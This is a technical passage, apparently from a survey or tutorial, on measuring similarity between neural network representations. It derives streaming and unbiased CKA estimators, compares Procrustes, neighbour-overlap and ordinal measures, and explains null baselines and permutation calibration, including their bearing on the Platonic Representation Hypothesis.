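Linear CKA uses $K = XX^{\mathsf T}$ and $L = YY^{\mathsf T}$. The identity between Gram and feature matrices then turns the same score into

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}.$$

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten convolutional networks with the same architecture, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted how often it was at the same depth.

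| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Linear HSIC (CKA without the division) | 22.2% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

The networks had ten layers, so guessing would be right roughly 10% of the time. This result made CKA the standard choice, but it is weaker evidence about language models. When the same team compared the 12 sublayers of transformer encoders, all the measures did clearly better than chance, and the mean squared CCA correlation was among the best. However, CCA did not detect differences in scale between the outputs of attention and feed-forward sublayers.

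"CKA" can refer to several different formulas. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) found 12 variants in five code repositories, which differed in the kernel, the HSIC estimator and the final score (some take the arccosine to get a distance). The variants gave widely different values for the same pair of datasets, and no simple rescaling converted one into another. The test data had only 40 samples of 20 features, so the choice of estimator mattered far more than it would with millions of tokens. Papers that report CKA should still state all three choices.

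### The cost of each form

The next table shows the memory needed to compute one linear CKA score at 32 bits per number. The Gram form needs two matrices and the covariance form needs three.

| Data | Gram form: memory | Gram form: multiplications | Covariance form: memory | Covariance form: multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 20.48 million tokens | 3.4 PB | $3.4 \times 10^{18}$ | 201 MB | $1.0 \times 10^{15}$ |
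| Language model, 10,000 documents | 0.8 GB | $8.2 \times 10^{11}$ | 201 MB | $5.0 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Flattened convolutional layer, 10,000 images | 0.8 GB | $1.3 \times 10^{13}$ | 52 GB | $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ |

On a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, the calculation for the token case takes about 4.8 hours in Gram form and 5 seconds in covariance form. The Gram form is better only when the matrix has more columns than rows, as in the flattened convolutional layer.

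The covariance form is fast and memory-efficient enough to use during training. *Beyond Output Matching* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added linear CKA to the loss of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and computed it at every step from all the tokens in the current batch. This lengthened each step by 0.5% and raised peak memory use by 7%.

### The unbiased estimator in one pass

The HSIC formula above includes each sample's inner product with itself, which inflates the score when samples are few. Song and colleagues proposed an unbiased estimator that sets these diagonal entries to zero. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the sums of row $i$ in the two Gram matrices after this change, it is

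$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i\ne j}K_{ij}L_{ij} + \frac{\sum_i p_i\,\sum_i q_i}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2\sum_i p_iq_i}{n-2}\right].$$

The formula seems to require both $n \times n$ matrices, but for a linear kernel it doesn't. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the activations of token $i$ in the two layers, with squared lengths $a_i = \lVert x_i\rVert^2$ and $b_i = \lVert y_i\rVert^2$. While the documents pass through the model, the program adds up

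$$M = \sum_i x_i y_i^{\mathsf T}, \quad s_X = \sum_i x_i, \quad s_Y = \sum_i y_i, \quad u = \sum_i b_i x_i, \quad v = \sum_i a_i y_i,$$

and three single numbers, $\alpha = \sum_i a_i$, $\beta = \sum_i b_i$ and $\gamma = \sum_i a_i b_i$.

The first term leaves out the pairs with $i = j$. Summing $K_{ij}L_{ij}$ over all pairs gives $\lVert M\rVert_F^2$, and the diagonal contributes $a_ib_i$ for each token, so

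$$\sum_{i\ne j}K_{ij}L_{ij} = \lVert M\rVert_F^2 - \gamma.$$

The sum of all the entries of $K$ is the inner product of $s_X$ with itself. Removing the diagonal gives

$$\sum_i p_i = \lVert s_X\rVert^2 - \alpha, \qquad \sum_i q_i = \lVert s_Y\rVert^2 - \beta.$$

For the last term, the row sums are $p_i = x_i^{\mathsf T}s_X - a_i$ and $q_i = y_i^{\mathsf T}s_Y - b_i$. Multiplying the two and summing over $i$ gives

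$$\sum_i p_iq_i = s_X^{\mathsf T}M s_Y - s_X^{\mathsf T}u - s_Y^{\mathsf T}v + \gamma.$$

Every quantity on the right is a running total. To get $\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,K)$, the program uses the same formulas with $y_i = x_i$. The cross-product matrix $M$ is by far the largest total, but a survey of all pairs of layers already stores it for each pair. The weighted sums $u$ and $v$ for every pair among 32 layers take another 34 MB at 64-bit precision.

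Adding a constant vector to every activation doesn't change $\mathrm{HSIC}_1$, so the program doesn't need the exact mean in advance. It should still subtract an approximate mean, because otherwise the three terms can be huge numbers that almost cancel. Massive activations also require care with number formats, because the square of an entry of 2,600 is 6.8 million, far above the float16 limit, and $\gamma$ contains fourth powers. A good test is to compare the code's result on a few hundred tokens with the value computed from explicit Gram matrices.

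The estimator is unbiased only if the rows are independent. It removes each token's similarity to itself but not its similarity to other tokens from the same document.

### When minibatches are still useful

Nguyen and colleagues avoided large matrices by computing the unbiased estimate on small batches. With $K_b$ and $L_b$ for the Gram matrices of batch $b$, their score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{minibatch}} = \frac{\sum_b \mathrm{HSIC}_1(K_b,L_b)}{\sqrt{\sum_b \mathrm{HSIC}_1(K_b,K_b)}\,\sqrt{\sum_b \mathrm{HSIC}_1(L_b,L_b)}}.$$

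"Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?" estimates centered kernel alignment (CKA) from batches of 256 images, drawing new batches on each of ten passes through the test set. The paper proves that this estimate converges to the value for the whole dataset. The method needs an unbiased estimator of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), from which CKA is calculated, because with the ordinary estimator the score would depend on the batch size.

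When similarity between language model representations is computed in batches, the sums across batches have to come before the division. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, compared this procedure with computing a complete score for each batch and averaging the scores. Averaging was less accurate, with errors between 0.01 and 0.1 for the measures they tested, using batches of 100.

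Each batch also has to mix documents. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared Pythia models using one sequence of 1,024 tokens per batch and averaged the scores of 1,000 batches. Because $\mathrm{HSIC}_1$ ignores the mean of each batch, such a score leaves out differences between sequences and measures similarity within a text, which corresponds to $C_{\text{within}}$. By contrast, 256 tokens drawn at random from the 10,000 documents of the running example form 32,640 pairs, of which only about three come from the same document.

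For linear CKA at a width of 4,096, the one-pass totals give the exact value for the full dataset, so minibatches are unnecessary. Minibatches are still useful when rows are very wide. If each row joins all the activations of a 2,048-token document, one covariance matrix would take 281 TB, while a batch of 256 such rows needs only two 256 × 256 matrices.

Minibatches are also useful for nonlinear kernels, which have no exact $d \times d$ form. The most common is the *radial basis function* (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, where a small bandwidth $\sigma$ gives weight only to close pairs. A large $\sigma$ gives no advantage over the linear kernel, because the RBF kernel is then approximately $1 - \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$, and centring removes everything except the inner product $x_i^{\mathsf T}x_j/\sigma^2$. Kornblith and colleagues found similar results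 with both kernels in most experiments. With the RBF kernel, their accuracy in matching layers was 99.3% at a bandwidth of 0.8 times the median distance and 80.6% at 0.2 times.

### Procrustes distance

The *orthogonal Procrustes distance* measures what remains after rotating one representation onto the other as closely as possible. If both layers have the same width, its square is

$$\min_{R^{\mathsf T}R = I}\lVert Y - XR\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_* ,$$

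where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. Expanding the square on the left gives the two squared norms minus $2\operatorname{tr}(R^{\mathsf T}X^{\mathsf T}Y)$, and the best rotation makes that trace equal to the sum of the singular values. Researchers usually scale both matrices to $\lVert X\rVert_F = \lVert Y\rVert_F = 1$, so that the squared distance lies between 0 and 2. Like CKA, the scaled version then ignores rotations and overall scale.

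The streaming totals already contain $X^{\mathsf T}Y$, so the only extra computation is one singular value decomposition per pair of layers, which takes seconds for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared singular values, while Procrustes distance uses the sum of the same values unsquared, so CKA gives more weight to strong directions. When two layers have only PC1 in common and it holds 90% of the variance in each, CKA is about 0.99, but the squared Procrustes distance is 0.2, a tenth of its maximum. If PC1 holds 99.9%, both measures indicate almost perfect agreement, so it is still necessary to check the PC1 share when using Procrustes distance.

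### Overlap of nearest neighbours

*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* compares only local structure. For each sample, the researcher finds the $k$ closest other samples in each layer, counts how many appear in both lists and divides by $k$. The score is the average over all samples. CKNNA, a related measure that Huh and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines this idea with CKA. In the notation of *RL's Razor* (2025), it replaces each inner product $\sum_{ij}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}$ of centred Gram matrices with

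$$\sum_{ij}\alpha(i,j)\,\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij},$$

where $\alpha(i,j)$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are mutual neighbours in both layers and 0 otherwise. If all pairs count as neighbours, CKNNA is ordinary CKA.

Finding exact neighbours takes as many multiplications as computing a Gram matrix. For the running example, that is about 2.4 hours of GPU time per layer, or more than three days for all 32. It needs little storage because the program can discard each distance after updating the list of nearest neighbours, and ten neighbours per token take up 0.8 GB.

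Approximate neighbour search is much faster than exact search. One common method groups the 20.48 million activations into about 4,500 clusters. For each token, it finds the 16 closest cluster centres and searches only those clusters, which takes about 77,000 comparisons instead of 20 million. The search misses some neighbours, which lowers the measured overlap. If two separately built indexes each find 90% of the true neighbours, even a layer compared with itself scores only about 0.81. To estimate how many neighbours the search misses, the researcher can compare its results with the exact neighbours of 1,000 random tokens, which take under a second of GPU time to find.

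Subsampling can distort similarity measures based on nearest neighbours, because a token's ten nearest neighbours among 10,000 tokens are much farther away than its ten nearest among 20 million. Soares and colleagues found that batched estimates of neighbour overlap and CKNNA stayed inaccurate even with more batches. In deep layers, all the tokens of a document also share an offset, so many of a token's neighbours probably come from its own document, a problem that doesn't arise with images. Excluding those tokens from the search gives a better test of whether two layers organise content in the same way.

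Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, proposed a compromise between local and global measures called *manifold-approximated kernel alignment* (MKA). It keeps only each sample's $k$ nearest neighbours and gives closer ones more weight. Every row of the kernel matrix sums to the same value, which limits the influence of isolated points. On synthetic data, MKA scores depended much less on $k$ than those of a CKA variant restricted to nearest neighbours.

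### Ordinal indices

Soares and colleagues proposed comparing only the order of distances. Their *triplet similarity index* is the share of triplets, each made up of an anchor sample and two others, in which the same sample is closer to the anchor in both layers. The *quadruplet similarity index* uses two separate pairs of samples and is the share of cases in which the same pair is closer together in both layers. If two representations are unrelated and have no tied distances, both indices have an expected value of 0.5, whatever the width or number of samples. Corrupting 2% of the samples can change the triplet index by at most about 0.06.

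An exact calculation takes time on the order of $n^2\log n$, but a random sample of triplets is enough. Each comparison either agrees or doesn't, so the estimate behaves like an opinion poll. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the exact value with probability at least $1-\delta$, the researcher needs

$$\left\lceil \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right\rceil$$

triplets or quadruplets. For an error of 0.01 with 95% probability, this is 18,445, whether the dataset contains ten thousand tokens or ten billion. An error of 0.001 takes 1.8 million. The researcher can choose the triplets before running the model and save only the tokens they contain, which take up less than 0.5 GB per layer for the smaller number.

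This guarantee applies only to the index for the tokens at hand. Estimating the uncertainty from having sampled these documents instead of others still requires a cluster bootstrap.

The triplet index is also less sensitive to local structure than its theory suggests. Soares and colleagues describe the index as covering all scales at once, and they prove that it equals 1 exactly when the neighbour overlap equals 1 for every $k$ up to $n-2$. That equivalence holds only for perfect agreement. With 20.48 million tokens, the chance that a random triplet includes one of the anchor's ten nearest neighbours is about one in a million. Those ten neighbours could be completely different in two layers, and the index could still be almost 1. Triplets drawn within a document, or from a list of near neighbours, would test local structure directly.

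The quadruplet index can detect changes of scale that leave each sample's neighbour order intact. For example, suppose four points lie on a line at 0, 1, $D$ and $D+2$, with $D$ very large. Moving the last point to $D+1$ leaves the triplet index at 1 but lowers the quadruplet index to 1/3. Moving it to $D+1.01$ instead would leave both at 1, because an ordinal index changes only when a comparison between distances becomes a tie or reverses.

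The paper's experiments used synthetic data, vision transformers and CLIP, which embeds images and short captions. There is no comparable test on the token activations of a large language model.

### Which measures track behaviour

Mathematical properties alone don't show whether a measure responds to differences that matter. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore those that don't. They began with BERT, an early language model with 12 layers of width 768, which other researchers had trained repeatedly from different random starts.

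PWCCA was too sensitive to the random start. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two models trained from different random starts than between the seventh layer and any other layer within one model. CKA was not sensitive enough to the removal of principal components. The team deleted the last layer's principal components, smallest first, until the distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between two random starts. With CKA, they had to delete 97% of the components, by which time a probe's accuracy at classifying sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. With Procrustes distance, they had to delete about 85%, which lowered accuracy to about 70%. With PWCCA, they had to delete about 55%, which lowered it to about 75%.

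They then compared many models and measured the rank correlation between representational distance and difference in behaviour.

| What varied between models | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Random start and layer | Probe, sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Random start and deleted components | Probe, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
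| Fine-tuning run | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning run | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning run | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes distance as the most consistent measure, though its average score of 0.58 is only slightly higher than CKA's 0.56 and PWCCA's 0.54. Scores varied much more between tests than between measures. Every measure did well at distinguishing layers of different quality, but none could predict which fully retrained model would handle numbers better.

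*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much broader benchmark, with 24 measures and 14 architectures for images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether similarity correlates with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three others check whether a measure can group models by how they were trained: with partly random labels, with misleading shortcuts in the data, or with different amounts of data augmentation. The last test checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

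Islam and colleagues later ran the ReSi benchmark with MKA included and found that no measure performed best in all three domains. MKA had the best average rank on images. On text, with BERT and a smaller variant called ALBERT, CKA with an RBF kernel clearly performed best. Newer local measures are therefore probably not automatically better for language models. But all of ReSi's models are classifiers, and the largest language model among them has 1.7 billion parameters. ReSi also uses one vector per text, so it does not test comparisons of token activations in long documents.

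Results on other language models are mixed. Brown and colleagues took the 100 fine-tuned BERT models that Ding and colleagues had tested on the misleading sentence pairs, and compared the ten most accurate on those pairs with the ten least accurate. All 20 perform almost equally well on ordinary data, but CKA showed the two groups diverging in roughly the last quarter of the layers. CKA can evidently separate the extremes, even though its correlation across all 100 models is only 0.46.

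In the Pythia family, the same team found that the middle layers of the 2.8-billion-parameter model were unlike those of the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. This difference does not show up in benchmark scores, which improve steadily with size. One possible cause is that the 2.8-billion-parameter model's attention heads have 80 dimensions each, compared with 128 or 256 in the other three. The team did not remove the first principal component, so a difference in massive activations could also explain the result.

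*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) compared a model's representations of different languages. In Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, pairs of languages with more consistent answers to multiple-choice questions also had more similar last-token states for translated sentences. The comparison subtracted the similarity between sentences that were not translations of each other, which removes whatever all sentences share. It covered only some layers, and the result is purely correlational.

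A model can perform better even as its representations become less similar to the original's. Tu and colleagues rounded the weights of Nemotron 3 Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model, to four bits, which left an average CKA of 0.993 with the original. They then trained the rounded model to reproduce the original's output probabilities. Average CKA fell to 0.958, and CKA in the last layer fell to 0.740, yet accuracy rose from 85.0% to 87.9% on competition mathematics and from 71.6% to 72.7% on science questions. Coding accuracy stayed at 68.9%. Tu and colleagues call the change in representations degradation, but these scores don't support that description.

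Adding CKA to the training loss restored the average to 0.994 and raised accuracy to 70.3% on coding and 88.3% on mathematics, so preserving the original geometry may still help. But the gains are small, and a representation can change a lot without the model getting worse.

### Choosing by the differences to ignore

| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | Needed for 20.48 million tokens |
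|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | Streaming totals, and far more independent samples than dimensions |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | Streaming totals |
| Procrustes, scaled | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | Streaming totals and one SVD per pair |
| Neighbour overlap | Anything that preserves each sample's $k$ nearest neighbours | Approximate search |
| Triplet index | Anything that preserves the order of distances from each sample | A few tens of thousands of saved tokens |
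| Quadruplet index | Anything that preserves the order of distances between separate pairs | A few tens of thousands of saved tokens |

For two networks trained separately, the axes are arbitrary but the relative strength of directions probably isn't, so linear CKA or Procrustes distance is a sensible default. Computing both is worthwhile, along with CCA if there are enough independent samples, because all three use the same totals. If CKA is high and CCA is low, the layers are similar in their strong directions and differ in their weak ones. Linear regression suits the narrower question of whether one layer contains the information in another. Its asymmetry is useful here because one layer may contain everything in the other but not the reverse.

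For two versions of the same network, such as a model before and after rounding its weights, the direct difference $\lVert x_i - y_i\rVert^2$, relative to the variance, is more informative than CKA. The later layers depend on particular axes, so rotating the representation would ruin the model's output but leave CKA at 1. Brown and colleagues used a stricter test called *stitching*, in which they fed the output of one fine-tuned BERT's early layers into the late layers of another and measured the loss of accuracy. Stitching also works for separately trained models if a trainable linear map is placed in between, though training the map takes extra computation.

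Neighbour overlap suits questions about retrieval, where only the closest matches matter, but it can miss large changes among more distant points. Soares and colleagues built three tight clusters and moved one of them far away, and both neighbour overlap and CKNNA stayed at 1. They also shuffled the points within one of two distant clusters, and CKA approached 1 as the distance between the clusters grew. Token activations often form such clusters, such as by language or document type, so a high CKA over a mixed corpus may show only that both layers separate the same groups.

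Centring can remove differences that a similarity measure would otherwise detect. Subtracting each document's mean from its tokens removes all differences between documents from CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance, while using only the document means removes all variation within documents. If a mixed corpus gives a CKA of 0.95 with ordinary centring and 0.5 after subtracting document means, the two layers have similar relationships between documents but much less similar relationships between the tokens within them.

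## Telling similarity from chance and from bias

Two tables of random numbers with 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns each have a linear CKA of about 0.80. A score between two layers therefore means little without its *null baseline*, the average score the same measure gives to unrelated representations. Scores can also be too low when a researcher records only some of the units.

### The CKA of unrelated data

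Let $X$ and $Y$ be $n \times d$ tables of independent standard normal numbers with centred columns. Each entry of $Y^{\mathsf T}X$ then behaves like a sum of $n-1$ products of independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, so its expected square is $n-1$. There are $d^2$ entries, which gives

$$\mathbb E\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2 = (n-1)\,d^2 .$$

The matrix $X^{\mathsf T}X$ in the denominator has $d$ diagonal entries. Each is a sum of $n-1$ squares, with mean $n-1$ and variance $2(n-1)$, so its expected square is $(n-1)(n+1)$. The other $d(d-1)$ entries have an expected square of $n-1$. Together,

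$$\mathbb E\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2 = (n-1)\,d\,(n+d).$$

Dividing the first result by the second gives the baseline

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{null}} \approx \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

At a width of 4,096, this is 0.80 for 1,000 samples, 0.29 for 10,000 and 0.04 for 100,000. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) quote a formula by Smilde and colleagues for unequal widths, which gives almost the same value when the widths match.

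The bias does not go away when the layers really are related. Suppose each column of $X$ has correlation $r$ with the matching column of $Y$ and no other column, so that the CKA over unlimited data is $r^2$. The same calculation gives an expected score of about

$$r^2 + (1-r^2)\,\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

If the true value is 0.5, the score is about 0.90 with 1,000 samples and 0.65 with 10,000. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that, for a fixed number of samples, the score approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever the true value.

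### Real activations have a lower baseline

Real layers spread their variance unevenly. What matters then is the *participation ratio* of the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix,

$$\gamma = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i\lambda_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

which equals $d$ if all directions have the same variance and is close to 1 if one direction dominates. For normally distributed data, repeating the derivation with unequal variances replaces $d$ with $\gamma$, so the baseline is $\gamma/(n+\gamma)$.

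A more useful version needs no assumption about the distribution. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each sample in $X$ has a random partner, and average the score over all possible shuffles. The entries of the centred Gram matrix $L$ add up to zero. On average over shuffles, each diagonal entry therefore becomes $\operatorname{tr}(L)/n$ and each off-diagonal entry $-\operatorname{tr}(L)/(n(n-1))$, which is the centring matrix $H$ times $\operatorname{tr}(L)/(n-1)$. Since $\operatorname{tr}(KH) = \operatorname{tr}(K)$, the average score is exactly

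$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(K)\operatorname{tr}(L)}{(n-1)\,\lVert K\rVert_F\lVert L\rVert_F} = \frac{\sqrt{\hat\gamma_X\hat\gamma_Y}}{n-1},$$

where $\hat\gamma$ is the participation ratio of the recorded sample. Both the trace and the norm are the same for $XX^{\mathsf T}$ and $X^{\mathsf T}X$, so a researcher can compute this baseline from the streaming totals without shuffling anything.

Neighbour overlap has a much simpler baseline. If the layers are unrelated, each of a sample's $k$ nearest neighbours in the first layer has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being among its $k$ nearest in the second. The average overlap is therefore $k/(n-1)$, regardless of width.

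| Samples | CKA, equal variances, $d = 4{,}096$ | CKA, $\gamma = 100$ | CKA, 90% of variance on PC1 | Neighbour overlap, $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

The fourth column does not justify trusting CKA in layers with massive activations. PC1 alone can produce high scores there, and these scores are far above chance because the layers do agree about which tokens have massive activations. Comparison with a null baseline can't show whether that agreement is interesting.

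Other measures have their own baselines. In simulations with unrelated data, Gröger and colleagues found that Procrustes similarity rises with width, much as CKA does. Mean CCA peaks when the width is close to the number of samples, and PWCCA approaches its maximum once the width exceeds that number.

### Random matrices and shuffled brain data

Murphy and colleagues compared a fixed random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. The ordinary, biased CKA rose with the number of columns. It should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 according to the formula they quote, and could approach 1 only if both matrices had many more than 1,024 columns. CKA with the unbiased HSIC estimator stayed near zero throughout.

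They then compared two convolutional networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same images. The functional MRI data covered 720 images, with up to about 1,100 measurement points per brain region. Shuffling the brain data so that each image had the wrong response lowered biased CKA only slightly. Unbiased CKA gave small positive values for the correct order and fell to zero after shuffling. With magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, even the correct order gave no positive score.

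Biased CKA gave different scores for shuffled brain data and for random numbers of the same shape. Murphy and colleagues suggest that it responds partly to a general pattern typical of brain responses. The exact average over shuffles offers a simpler explanation, because it depends only on the two participation ratios and the number of samples. Measurement points in a brain region are correlated, which lowers the participation ratio. Random numbers drawn separately for each point lack these correlations, even when their means and variances match those of the recordings.

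### Scores that are too low because units are missing

The unbiased HSIC estimator corrects the error caused by a limited number of samples. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that an error in the opposite direction remains when the columns are also a sample, as when an electrode array records a few hundred neurons out of millions.

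The error comes from the denominator of CKA, which compares each representation with itself. That comparison pairs every recorded unit with every recorded unit, including itself, and the self-pairs make the result too large. The numerator compares different units from two systems, so it has no self-pairs. If every unit has the same variance and $Q$ units are recorded from each system, the score is approximately

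$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\dfrac{\gamma_X-1}{Q_X}\right)\left(1+\dfrac{\gamma_Y-1}{Q_Y}\right)}} .$$

With 200 units from each of two identical representations of participation ratio 300, the score is 0.40 instead of 1, and adding samples does not help. The corrected estimator of Chun and colleagues leaves out the self-pairs of units as well as those of samples. They tested it on recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques. Two separate sets of electrodes in the same region of one animal should give a CKA of about 1, and the corrected estimator came close to this with very few electrodes, while the ordinary versions were far too low. Between the two animals, the corrected estimator gave about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT, listed from the earliest of these visual areas to the latest.

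Murphy and colleagues took unbiased CKA's score of zero in the random-matrix experiment as evidence that the measure no longer depends on the number of units. Chun and colleagues reply that this independence holds only when the true similarity is zero, because multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

For an artificial network, a researcher can read every unit. If the question concerns these two particular layers, the columns are the whole population and there is nothing to correct. The error returns in three situations:

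- The researcher keeps only some columns, or a random projection, to save storage. With a participation ratio of 100 and independent projections to 512 numbers, two identical layers score about 0.84. If both layers have the same width, using the same projection for both avoids this penalty for identical layers, although self-pairs then affect the numerator too.
- The other system is a brain, or a model from which only some units are available.
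- The claim concerns all networks of a given design, and the units of one trained layer stand in for the units that training might have produced.

Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, show which part of the representation is lost when few units are measured. They write CKA as a weighted sum of overlaps between the eigenvectors of the two Gram matrices, in which strong eigenvectors count most. With few units, each measured eigenvector mixes with others. In a simple case, where one direction is strong and the background variance is equal in all others, there is a threshold above which the measured eigenvector stays close to the true one. Below it, the measured eigenvector is spread over the background and carries almost no information about the true one. Their predictions matched the activations of the image network ResNet18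 after random projection to between 10 and 5,000 units.

They also work backwards from the measured overlaps to the true ones. They assume that the true eigenvalues fall off as a power law, fit the rate of decline to the measured eigenvalues, calculate how much mixing this implies, and search for the true overlaps that would have produced the measured ones. The method can recover only the leading directions, but these contribute most to CKA. The power law is plausible for visual cortex, but a language model layer in which one direction holds 99% of the variance does not follow it. A researcher would have to remove that direction first or assume a different shape for the eigenvalues' decline.

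### Calibration by permutation

The unbiased estimator works for CKA, but most measures have no such correction. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure that applies to any of them:

1. Compute the observed score $s_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$ at random and recompute the score. Repeat this $N$ times. They recommend at least 200 repetitions.
3. Sort all $N+1$ scores, including the observed one, from lowest to highest. For a 5% significance level, the threshold $\tau$ is the score at position $\lceil 0.95\,(N+1)\rceil$, which is the 191st of 201.
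4. Rescale what lies above the threshold:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right),$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, usually 1.

5. Report the p-value as well, which is 1 plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the observed one, divided by $N+1$.

The rescaling subtracts the baseline and then divides by the distance from the baseline to 1. In the earlier example with a true CKA of 0.5 and 10,000 samples, the score is 0.645 and the baseline 0.29. Subtraction alone gives about 0.36, while $(0.645-0.29)/(1-0.29)$ gives 0.5. The calibrated value is slightly below 0.5 because the threshold lies slightly above the average shuffled score. Dividing instead by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores, as a z-score does, caused distortions when the distribution of those scores was skewed.

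Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which can score high by chance because it is picked from so many pairs. Two 32-layer models give 1,024 pairs. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be more than three standard deviations above the mean. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with depth because deeper models have more pairs.

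The correction repeats the whole search for every shuffle. Each time, the researcher applies the same shuffle to all layers of the second model, to preserve the similarity between neighbouring layers, then recomputes all 1,024 scores and keeps the highest. The researcher then sets the threshold from the list of these highest scores. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still produced inflated scores.

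With about a thousand samples, shuffling takes little compute because it only relabels the rows and columns of a Gram matrix. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old graphics card. With millions of tokens, the Gram matrix is impractically large, and every shuffle requires a new pass over stored activations to recompute $Y^{\mathsf T}X$. The exact formula for the average shuffled score avoids these passes, but it gives no threshold or p-value.

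Calibration also depends on what counts as unrelated. Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through two random networks, which they regard as having no systematic similarity, and found a calibrated CKA of zero. Chun and colleagues use a nearly identical set-up, random linear units given the same inputs, as an example with a true CKA of 1. Both can be right, because with $D$ independent input dimensions and $d$ random linear units per network, the CKA over unlimited samples is about $d/(D+d)$. This is close to zero when the inputs have far more dimensions than the network has units, and it approaches 1 as the network gets wider, because wide random projections preserve the geometry of their inputs.

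### Do models converge as they grow?

Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* in 2024, which holds that networks trained on different data, even when one is trained on images and another on text, represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. But larger models are also wider and deeper, so a rising similarity score could come from the width or depth bias that calibration removes.

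Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with 1,024 pairs of images and texts. They compared three families of language models (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with five families of image models. This gave 204 pairs of models, and they used the best pair of layers for each. The ratio of width to sample count went up to 8. At that ratio, unrelated data with equal variances would have a CKA of 0.89. The table shows the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity score.

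| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, $k = 10$ | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Much of the trend in the global measures disappears, while the trend in the neighbour measures remains. Comparing video models with the same language models gave the same pattern. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together but not on the overall geometry, which they call the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*.

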